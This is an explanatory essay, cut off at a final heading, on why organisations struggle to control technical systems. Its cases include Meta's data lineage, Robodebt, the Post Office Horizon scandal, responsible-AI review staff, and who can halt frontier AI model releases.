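Suppose the directors of the invented bank forbid the use of payment records to advertise loans. The records start in one database table. Every night a program combines them with account details in a second table, and another program uses the result to give each customer a "spending score". The marketing team uses this score to choose whom to contact. Engineers could lock the first table, but the existing scores would remain in a column without "payments" in its name. To carry out the order, the engineers need to know where the score came from. They also need to know what each program uses it for, because the fraud team reads the same column and the directors don't object to that.

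*Data lineage* is a record of where data came from and where it went, and small gaps in it can hide many tables. If every table feeds three others, one table has 363 descendants within five steps. If the bank has recorded 95 per cent of the links, an engineer who follows them will miss about 75 of these descendants, since a missing link also hides everything below it. The bank could block every table of unknown origin, but it might then stop catching fraud.

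Engineers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described this problem in an internal document in 2021. *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) quotes them comparing it to pouring a bottle of ink into a lake and then trying to put it back in the bottle. The engineers wrote that they could not "confidently make controlled policy changes or external commitments" (quoted in The Intercept, 2022), such as a promise not to use certain data for a certain purpose. European law requires companies to keep such promises. Facebook replied that the document did not show it was breaking the law, according to TechRadar's *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests*. That may be true, since a company can comply with a rule without being able to prove it, but regulators would have had to take Facebook's word for it.

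Court hearings in California produced similar evidence. Users were suing Facebook because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of people, and the court wanted to know what data Facebook held on a few of those users. In February 2022 Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, testified that he did not believe any single person could say what 55 of the company's systems stored. He said that engineers rarely drew diagrams of where data went and that the code was often "its own design document".

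The court's technical expert had also asked what 149 data systems were for and who used them. For each one, Facebook's lawyers answered that the company had not previously compiled this information. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Meta's internal use of data and the DMA* (2022), a campaign group's letter to the European Commission, concludes that Meta does not know what its systems do with people's data. This goes further than the lawyers' answer, because a company may be able to compile information it has not compiled before. Facebook also had a reason to stress the difficulty, because it was resisting a demand for documents, and the users' lawyers accused it of hiding a tool that made such searches easier. The 2021 document is better evidence because engineers wrote it for their colleagues, although they may have wanted a bigger budget.

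The scale of the search was an obstacle. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022), an automatic tool had identified 11,051 tables in one data warehouse that might contain information about the people suing Facebook. The court's expert adopted Facebook's proposal to search 500 of them, less than 5 per cent.

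Meta's managers had the right to restrict the data and plenty of engineers to do the work. But they lacked a reliable way to act on the system, largely because nobody had a complete model of where the data went. Better minutes or a more senior privacy officer would not have solved either problem.

### Restrictions that travel with the data

Meta used to rely on lists of who could open which table, and on checks that engineers wrote into individual programs. Meta (2024) explains that these controls needed frequent audits and became unworkable for rules that applied across dozens of systems. The company's replacement, Policy Zones, attaches restrictions to the data itself.

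At the bank, engineers would label the payment records "not for advertising". Whenever a program tried to copy them, Policy Zones would compare the labels on the source and the destination. It would let the program write to the spending-score table only if that table had the same restriction or a stricter one, and it would block the marketing team's program from reading the scores. A new rule at first only records forbidden flows. Once engineers have dealt with those, they turn on blocking, which also applies to programs written later. According to Meta (2025), by July 2025 the system was analysing tens of millions of data flows a day in Meta's data warehouse and also covered AI model training.

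Labels can spread to data that doesn't need them. A table that holds only the total number of payments the bank made last year would inherit the restriction, though it reveals nothing about any customer. Meta therefore lets engineers reclassify harmless data, which also lifts the restriction on everything derived from it. Who can reclassify data matters, because the marketing team could lift the block itself if it were allowed to reclassify the spending score. Meta says it controls who may create, attach and remove labels. But these claims come from the company's own accounts, and in 2024 some of its systems still used the older checks.

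The first label also has to be right. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a column called "age", which may hold a person's age or how long a computer should keep a temporary copy of some data. Fixed rules now classify about 85 per cent of requests, and a language model handles the rest, which are new or ambiguous. People must approve any new rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data. Every later control inherits a mistake made at this stage, as Meta acknowledges, so Policy Zones would enforce a wrong label just as efficiently.

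Courts have begun to demand information that Meta's engineers said the company lacked. JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Austria's Supreme Court gave Meta 14 days to tell one user, Max Schrems, where it had obtained his data, why it used the data and who had received it. Schrems, who founded the campaign group noyb, had spent 11 years on the case. According to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), the judges also held that Meta could not avoid the rules on sensitive data by arguing that it had no technical means of separating that data.

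### A tribunal that could cancel debts but not the calculation

Australia's Robodebt scheme was technically much easier to stop, because officials knew exactly which calculation was wrong. The scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, a method called income averaging. But benefits depended on what people had earned in each fortnight.

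Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the rest. She is entitled to the full benefit. Averaging her earnings over the year makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $100, it then looks as if she should have received only $50 a fortnight. The program therefore calculates that she owes $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850. She then has to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from five years ago.

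Lawyers warned officials before the scheme began, and the warnings continued until it ended.

| Date | Advice or decision | What happened to the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging does not fit the law | The proposal goes ahead, and ministers read that the law need not change |
| 8 March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, rules that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The government loses that case and goes on averaging |
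| August 2018 | An outside law firm reaches a similar conclusion in draft advice | Officials never ask for a final version, and averaging continues |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advises that these debts are unlawful | The government prepares to stop |
| 19 November 2019 | The government announces that it will no longer raise debts by averaging alone | New debts of this kind stop |
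| 27 November 2019 | The Federal Court declares one such debt invalid, with the government's consent | The government has already changed course |

Carney told The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* that he had thought the issue simple almost from the start. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister from the party that later took office said Carney had made five such rulings, and cited at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had found fault with averaging. The minister argued that the government could have appealed or changed its policy, but instead pretended the rulings were not happening. He had a political interest in saying so, but the dates support him.

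The tribunal reviewed one person's debt at a time, and its ruling did not oblige the department to treat anyone else differently. It did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt rarely heard of them. By accepting its defeats instead of appealing, the government avoided the risk of losing in the Federal Court, where the judgment would have been public and would have applied much more widely.

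Accepting losses in individual cases also cost the government very little. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had raised at least A$1.763 billion in invalid debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. About 381,000 of them had paid back A$751 million. At the average amount, losing 424 cases would have cost the government about A$1.7 million, a thousandth of what it was claiming. Officials therefore had an incentive to let individual cases go, though this does not prove that they reasoned this way. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

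Some of the people who should have learned from the rulings never read them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read Carney's decision. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, though the staff had other work. But she needed only a way to pick out the few that cast doubt on the whole scheme.

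The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and public servants who went to great lengths to help ministers find savings. The tribunal's rulings might therefore have changed nothing even if everyone had read them.

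The tribunal had a clear goal and understood the calculation, but it could act only on the debts the calculation produced. The department could have changed the calculation and was receiving accurate feedback, but it was pursuing savings. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, but it ran for almost three more years.

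Australia has since replaced the tribunal. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who led that tribunal, describes provisions meant to prevent a similar systemic failure. The new tribunal's president can report systemic problems to ministers, and a special panel can hear cases that raise important issues. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* tells agencies to learn from rulings against them. These changes make a ruling harder to overlook, but someone in the agency still has to alter the program.

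A rule could require an agency to pause a program after a tribunal rejected five of its decisions for the same legal reason. Under that rule, Carney's rulings alone would have paused Robodebt. The rule would also give a mistaken tribunal more power to disrupt lawful payments, so the agency would need a quick way to appeal. Australia was still far from such a rule in March 2026, when Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, used *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) to call for a law on automated government decisions.

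### An accounting system that only its supplier could see into

The directors of the British Post Office had more power over their computer system than the tribunal had over Robodebt. They could have ordered an inquiry, demanded changes from the supplier or stopped prosecuting people based on the system's figures. But most of what they heard about the system came from people with reasons to defend it.

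The system, Horizon, began recording transactions at Post Office branches in 1999. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and ran it. Most branches belonged to *subpostmasters*, self-employed people whom the Post Office expected to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. Bugs in Horizon created some of these shortfalls. Courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, and the Post Office brought most of the cases itself.

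Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports his finding that senior staff and some of their juniors "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Five more volumes will cover events in order, from Horizon's beginnings. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July 2026 that he was still some months from finishing and had to let the people he criticises respond first. Until those volumes appear, the fullest findings about the technology are in a High Court judgment of December 2019, and testimony to the inquiry adds some evidence of what directors knew.

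The High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete entries in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, some of the entries they added looked as if the branch had made them. The Post Office publicly denied for years that such changes were possible. Fujitsu's staff generally made them to correct errors, and there is better evidence that bugs caused shortfalls than that remote changes did. But remote access undermined the accounts as evidence, because a subpostmaster might truthfully deny making an entry recorded under her name.

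The Post Office relied largely on Fujitsu for information about the Horizon system. Its investigators had to ask Fujitsu for detailed transaction records, and the contract limited the number of free requests. When defendants questioned Horizon in court, the Post Office relied on a Fujitsu engineer as its expert witness. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that this engineer had known about bugs and had not told the courts. The engineer later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

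By then the directors knew that Horizon was fallible. In 2011 the Post Office's auditors had warned it about weak controls over Fujitsu staff with powerful access to the system. In 2012 the Post Office had hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, after members of parliament took up subpostmasters' complaints. Second Sight's interim report of July 2013 described two defects that had affected 76 branches. But it also said the firm had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, and directors who wanted reassurance could take it from that finding.

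Complaints had been arriving for more than a decade without leading to a full technical inquiry. The Post Office treated each one as a shortfall at a single branch that the subpostmaster had to account for. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters seldom could, because Fujitsu held the log of known errors. The engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia*'s wing were in much the same position, because they needed evidence from the pictures to prove that the pictures were necessary.

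An inquiry would also have threatened past convictions. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He warned that the company would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions. By this reasoning, each conviction gave the Post Office more to lose from finding out whether the system worked. Ismay later told the public inquiry that his superior had asked him only for reasons to be confident in Horizon.

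Even the reviews that took place were cut off from the people who could act on them. Second Sight complained that the Post Office was withholding prosecution files, and the Post Office ended the firm's contract in 2015. The next chairman, Tim Parker, commissioned a review from a senior barrister, who in early 2016 recommended further work on Horizon, including on remote access. Parker did not show the review to the other directors, on the advice of the company's top lawyer to keep it confidential. He has since said this was a mistake. The Post Office halted the recommended work after subpostmasters sued.

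The lawsuit by 555 claimants finally led to the technical inquiry. Their expert obtained Fujitsu's error log, which the Post Office had initially resisted disclosing, and the judge found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. Reversing the convictions one appeal at a time would have taken many years, so Parliament quashed hundreds at once in 2024.

The main condition for control that the directors lacked was feedback that did not pass through Fujitsu or managers defending past prosecutions. They could have obtained some without a lawsuit. A contract could have given the Post Office the right to read the error log and a list of every remote change, and the Post Office could have paid engineers from another company to compare these records with disputed shortfalls. The comparison would have been incomplete, because for several years Horizon recorded when Fujitsu's most privileged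 users signed on and off, but not what they changed.

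## What can AI review staff change in organisations that build or buy AI products?

The Post Office's directors had the power to change Horizon but received little reliable information about its faults. By contrast, review staff at companies that build AI products often can measure a fault but cannot make anyone fix it. They work in teams with names such as responsible AI, AI ethics, or trust and safety. They test whether a product treats some groups of people unfairly, look for harmful outputs and advise the engineers who build it. *Deployers*, the organisations that use AI in their own work, also have review staff. A deployer can refuse to use a product, but the supplier usually controls the model inside it.

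### Measuring a fault and getting it fixed

The researchers Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf called the people who took on this work "ethics owners". In a 2019 paper with danah boyd, they argued that three beliefs common in technology companies held ethics owners back: faith in technical solutions, in the judgement of talented people and in the market. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) looked for more concrete obstacles by interviewing 25 people, most of whom did or had done this work at technology companies.

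The main obstacle was the product launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and often consulted ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when a large change would have meant missing the launch date. One former engineer said that no vice president wanted to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. A director at another large company, whose algorithms academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

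Frequent reorganisations made this worse. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they depended on knowing the right people, and their companies kept moving those people around. One intern had three bosses in three months. If a reviewer has good relationships with ten product managers and 40 per cent of them change jobs each year, fewer than four are still in place after two years. The health physicists who collected radioactive waste at Eastern had much longer to earn trust.

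Like the shuttle engineers, ethics staff also had to prove that a danger was real. The intern's team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by making it less engaging. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were not built to produce it.

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked more directly whether this work changed products. They interviewed 26 professionals from eight American companies between February and July 2023. The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, since measuring a problem barely affects the product team, while fixing it may mean dropping a feature or missing a deadline. One of them joined a major launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though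 the company had well-developed guidelines and release procedures.

The staff won some changes. In one dispute over a generative AI product, they wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team kept the feature because it would help sales, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Teams with an established release process had more bargaining power, and a public crisis could briefly let them make almost any change they wanted.

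The most effective argument for a change was that the law required it. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. The next most effective argument was that the change would improve the product for its users. Review staff who use either argument rely on somebody else's authority, which limits what they can achieve. A manager who worked on fairness said there was virtually no way to get a problem fixed if the fix hurt the product and the problem carried no legal risk in the near future. Some teams moved from making AI easier to understand to working on legal compliance, and it was hard to justify fixing faults that affected only a small group of users.

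Some interviewees thought this division of power was right, because a product manager also has to consider cost and usefulness. That is a fair point, but it justifies giving her the final say only if she bears the consequences of a bad decision, and harm to the public may never affect her targets. The study relies on what staff remember and believe. Many of them admitted knowing little about how product teams made their final decisions, so they may have had more or less influence than they thought.

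### Persuasion as a full-time job

Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, studied how people get responsible AI work done without the power to order it. They interviewed 22 self-described advocates of responsible AI, 16 of them at a company where two of the researchers also worked. Only eight had the work in their job descriptions. The study describes 14 ways of winning colleagues over. Some advocates avoided the term "responsible AI", which made product teams defensive, and instead asked what might go wrong within a year. One showed executives a table with 50 rows, all marked red, and told them how many people and how much time it would take to improve. Another pointed out that a team had already adopted a safeguard when it decided not to run AI on confidential emails.

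Some advocates could rely on more than persuasion. One described a review committee that set a minimum standard, without which "you cannot ship". Another compared company policy to a hammer, and preferred to tap the nail gently and let someone else drive it in. Tact is easier when colleagues know that policy backs it up. The study does not report how often the committee blocked a product, so we can't tell whether tact or the threat of being blocked had more effect.

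The work was also tiring. One advocate had stopped spending much time on people who did not care and concentrated on those who did. Ahlawat and colleagues similarly found that the most willing product teams often already had a personal interest in ethics. Reviewers who depend on goodwill may therefore end up checking the products that need it least.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Early studies mostly described individuals improvising, while those since 2023 describe specialised jobs, routine fairness tests and formal policies. Yet more than 120 of the 161 report that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Both findings can be true because a company can turn a volunteer's project into a paid job without giving the person in that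 job any say over launches.

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two used controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI are probably more committed than their colleagues, and perhaps more frustrated. The literature mostly lacks counts of how many products changed after a review.

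Better checklists may not solve the problem either. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers who set out to improve one organisation's templates, checklists and audits. After about 22 hours of observation, they concluded that resistance from the people meant to use these tools was a more pressing problem.

### Meta automates its risk reviews

Review teams can disappear quickly. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or soon after their interviews. In February 2026, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its small "mission alignment" team and moved its members to other work. Meta has made a larger change by giving much of its reviewers' work to software.

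Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that, until 2025, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained for NPR, the American public radio network, described a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met these requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but only if the product team asked them to.

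This moves many of Meta's reviewers down the ladder of power, from having to approve a launch to being consulted only if the product team chooses. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* reports, citing The Information, that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches.

Meta disputes part of this account. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said that people write rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, goes to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

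In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to a New York Times report cited in The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Michel Protti, Meta's head of product compliance and privacy, told staff that technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). By March 2026 Meta was describing AI as the core of its risk review programme. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts check it for accuracy, with manual processes as the fallback.

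Automation could improve these reviews. Unlike an overloaded change board, software applies a rule consistently however many changes it has to review, and it can warn engineers while they are still writing the code. Experts would also have more time for difficult cases, unless the company cuts their numbers as fast as automation reduces their workload.

The weak point is the questionnaire, because a team may leave out a risk it has not noticed. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Where a requirement rests on the team's word, the answer on the form is no more reliable than the bank's tick beside "rollback tested". This matters less where software enforces the requirement, as Meta's Policy Zones does when it blocks a forbidden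 use of labelled data.

Suppose software approves 18,000 projects a year, and one in 100 of them hides a serious problem. If the questionnaires reveal half of these problems, the other 90 reach users. Meta says it audits the automated decisions. An audit of a random 5 per cent would catch four or five of the 90. That would give managers a rough idea of how often the software fails, but leave about 85 problems in place. Protti writes that the program's results are clear, but gives no figures for missed risks or stopped launches.

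The law has affected who decides. Meta announced internally that decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with its headquarters in Ireland. In the United States, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required Meta to review the privacy of its products, but Meta still planned to automate most of the reviews.

### What a buyer can change

Customers can give a supplier's review staff influence that their own managers do not. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies about what had made their employers take responsible AI more seriously. Thirteen of them mentioned customers, and all 16 mentioned fear of bad publicity. But that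 fear also led one company to keep quiet about its efforts in case journalists found them inadequate.

But a buyer's request for a change is only advice, so the buyer needs other powers in case the supplier refuses. Suppose the invented bank buys a chatbot that answers customers' questions and can refund fees, and the model runs on the supplier's computers. The bank can choose which records the chatbot reads, write its instructions and decide what it may do without a person's approval. It can't retrain the model, and it may not be able to find out why the chatbot gave a particular answer if only the supplier has the detailed logs. The supplier can also update the model. Even if the new version makes no more mistakes than the old one, it may make them on different questions, so the bank can no longer rely on its tests of the old version.

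The bank's most dependable limits are the ones in its own software. If its payment system rejects any chatbot refund above $50, the limit holds whatever the model does. If the chatbot wrongly grants 20 refunds a day, the bank loses at most $1,000 a day until somebody notices. An instruction to the chatbot not to refund more than $50 is less dependable, because the chatbot may not follow it.

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, for instance to identify patients whose condition might get worse. Of these hospitals, 79 per cent used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of all the hospitals with models, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had tested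 them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins tested more, as did those that built models themselves. The hospitals that depend most on a supplier may therefore be the least able to check its models.

In an older check of this kind, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of health-record systems, that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that the model had missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients in hospital. According to a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine, the university hospital's committee on clinical AI had already taken the model out of use in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed which patients came in and the model was raising spurious alerts.

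The committee could not repair Epic's model but could remove it, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without it. Epic later redesigned the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. We can't infer from one committee's success how most hospitals behave, and the national figures cover testing but not what hospitals did when a model failed.

### Rules on who must be able to stop

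A memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 requires American government agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI systems that do not meet minimum practices, such as testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt the practices. An agency's chief AI officer may grant a written waiver if compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work, but must report the waiver to the budget office.

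This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the system running, a protection the shuttle's engineers lacked. But the chief AI officer, who grants waivers, also has to promote the use of AI and so has a reason to grant them. The US Navy avoids this conflict with its submarines by giving the power to grant waivers to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. Agencies also need to know that a system is failing before they can stop it. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

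The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about the people involved. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, though it may control few of them if the supplier runs the system. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

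The act does not specify how much authority is enough. An employee who can reverse the system's decision about one job applicant has some authority, but the system may be making the same mistake about hundreds of others. The tribunal that reviewed Robodebt debts could cancel individual debts but could not stop the system that produced them. To correct a repeated error, an overseer needs the right to suspend the system.

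### Powers a deployer can keep

A deployer does not have to wait for these laws. Even when the supplier controls the model, it can keep several powers for itself.

| Power | What it allows the deployer to do | How the deployer can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Get notice of updates, read the logs, run its own tests and leave without a penalty | It signs the supplier's standard terms, or never uses the rights it has |
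| A fixed version | Keep using the version it has tested while it tests the next one | The supplier retires the old version |
| Access permissions | Limit which data the system reads and what it can do | Staff widen the permissions to save time |
| A manual fallback | Carry on working without the system | Trained staff leave or get out of practice |
| An off switch | Stop the system at once without the supplier's help | Nobody on duty may use it, or the work can't continue without the system |

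The deployer has to negotiate its contract terms, such as access to error logs, which the Post Office lacked, before it depends on the product. A small business may be unable to change a large supplier's terms, but it can set permissions, keep a fallback and refuse to connect the product to anything important.

Staying on one version is useful only if somebody tests its replacement in time. It can also leave a known fault or security weakness in use after the supplier has fixed it, so the deployer needs a quick way to approve urgent updates.

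How useful the off switch is depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose the bank's chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day, and a person would need ten minutes for each. Replacing it for a day would take about 48 people working seven hours each. If the bank has kept only ten, nearly 1,600 customers a day will get no answer, and the manager on duty will hesitate to switch the chatbot off even if she has the authority to. With 25 trained people, the bank could still answer about half the customers, starting with those who report fraud or a missing payment.

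## Who can stop a frontier AI model, and has anyone done so?

A bank can switch off its own chatbot, but other customers will go on using the model behind it. Only the company that built the model, or a government with power over that company, can withdraw it from everyone or halt the training of its successor. A handful of companies build the most capable models, known as *frontier models*. The best-known of these companies have written down who decides whether a model is safe enough. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, also paused or delayed work on new models. There is little public evidence that an oversight body made those decisions.

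| Company | Who decides on a release | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | A safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company |
| Anthropic | Its share prospectus leaves this unclear | The board, on which an independent trust appoints four of the seven directors |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, if the model has dangerous abilities | Google's top executives |
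| Meta | Senior managers | The chief executive, who controls most of the shareholder votes |

### The powers on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's usual procedure. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and recommends whether to release a model, and with what safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. Under the framework, the leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group is therefore on the second rung of the ladder of power, where a body is consulted. The board of directors can reverse the leadership's decisions.

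The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose against profit, under the control of the non-profit foundation. It also signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, who could have opposed the change. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), this memorandum gives the committee the right to block a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's executives can't simply withdraw this right, as the bank's head of payments could withdraw her promise, because it was granted in an agreement with the state.

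This right covers only releases, while much of the trouble in 2026 arose earlier, during research. The committee also depends on managers to tell it what a model can do. And many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, where, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business board's meetings without a vote.

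Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. To stop a model, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors, who would then have to instruct the chief executive or replace him. If one of the four sided with the other three, the trust would lose the vote. It could replace that director, but perhaps not before the model was launched.

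The prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could protect the company's mission or make them less independent.

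Anthropic also has its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version left release decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", and included a promise that Anthropic would not train or release more capable models unless it had safeguards to match. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. According to a report in Time magazine, it would now delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk. The company argued that stopping alone made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. That may be right, but the promise, like any revocable delegation, could be withdrawn once the company no longer thought it worth keeping.

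OpenAI has given itself a similar exception. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay stricter than the competitor.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a Frontier Safety Framework that lists abilities that could make a model dangerous. Under the February 2025 version, Google makes a model with such an ability generally available only after an internal governance body has accepted a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Formally, the body has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because developers need its approval. But its members work for Google, whose executives can rewrite the framework.

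In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promises to stop developing any model that poses a "critical" risk until the company has reduced the danger. Senior managers review the evidence and decide. Meta's directors would find it hard to overrule the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls more than half of the shareholder votes and could replace them.

### What the law adds

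California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. No state office can forbid a release under the act, but a company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so bad publicity may deter them more than the penalty does.

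The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue if it refuses. This is the clearest case of an outside body having the power to stop a particular model. But the power is only a few months old and covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw its model there and keep training and selling it elsewhere.

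OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with both laws. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. For European purposes, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks. But for details of who decides on a release, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which still leaves that decision to the chief executive, although the laws have added new duties around it.

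### Outside evaluators and the White House deadlines

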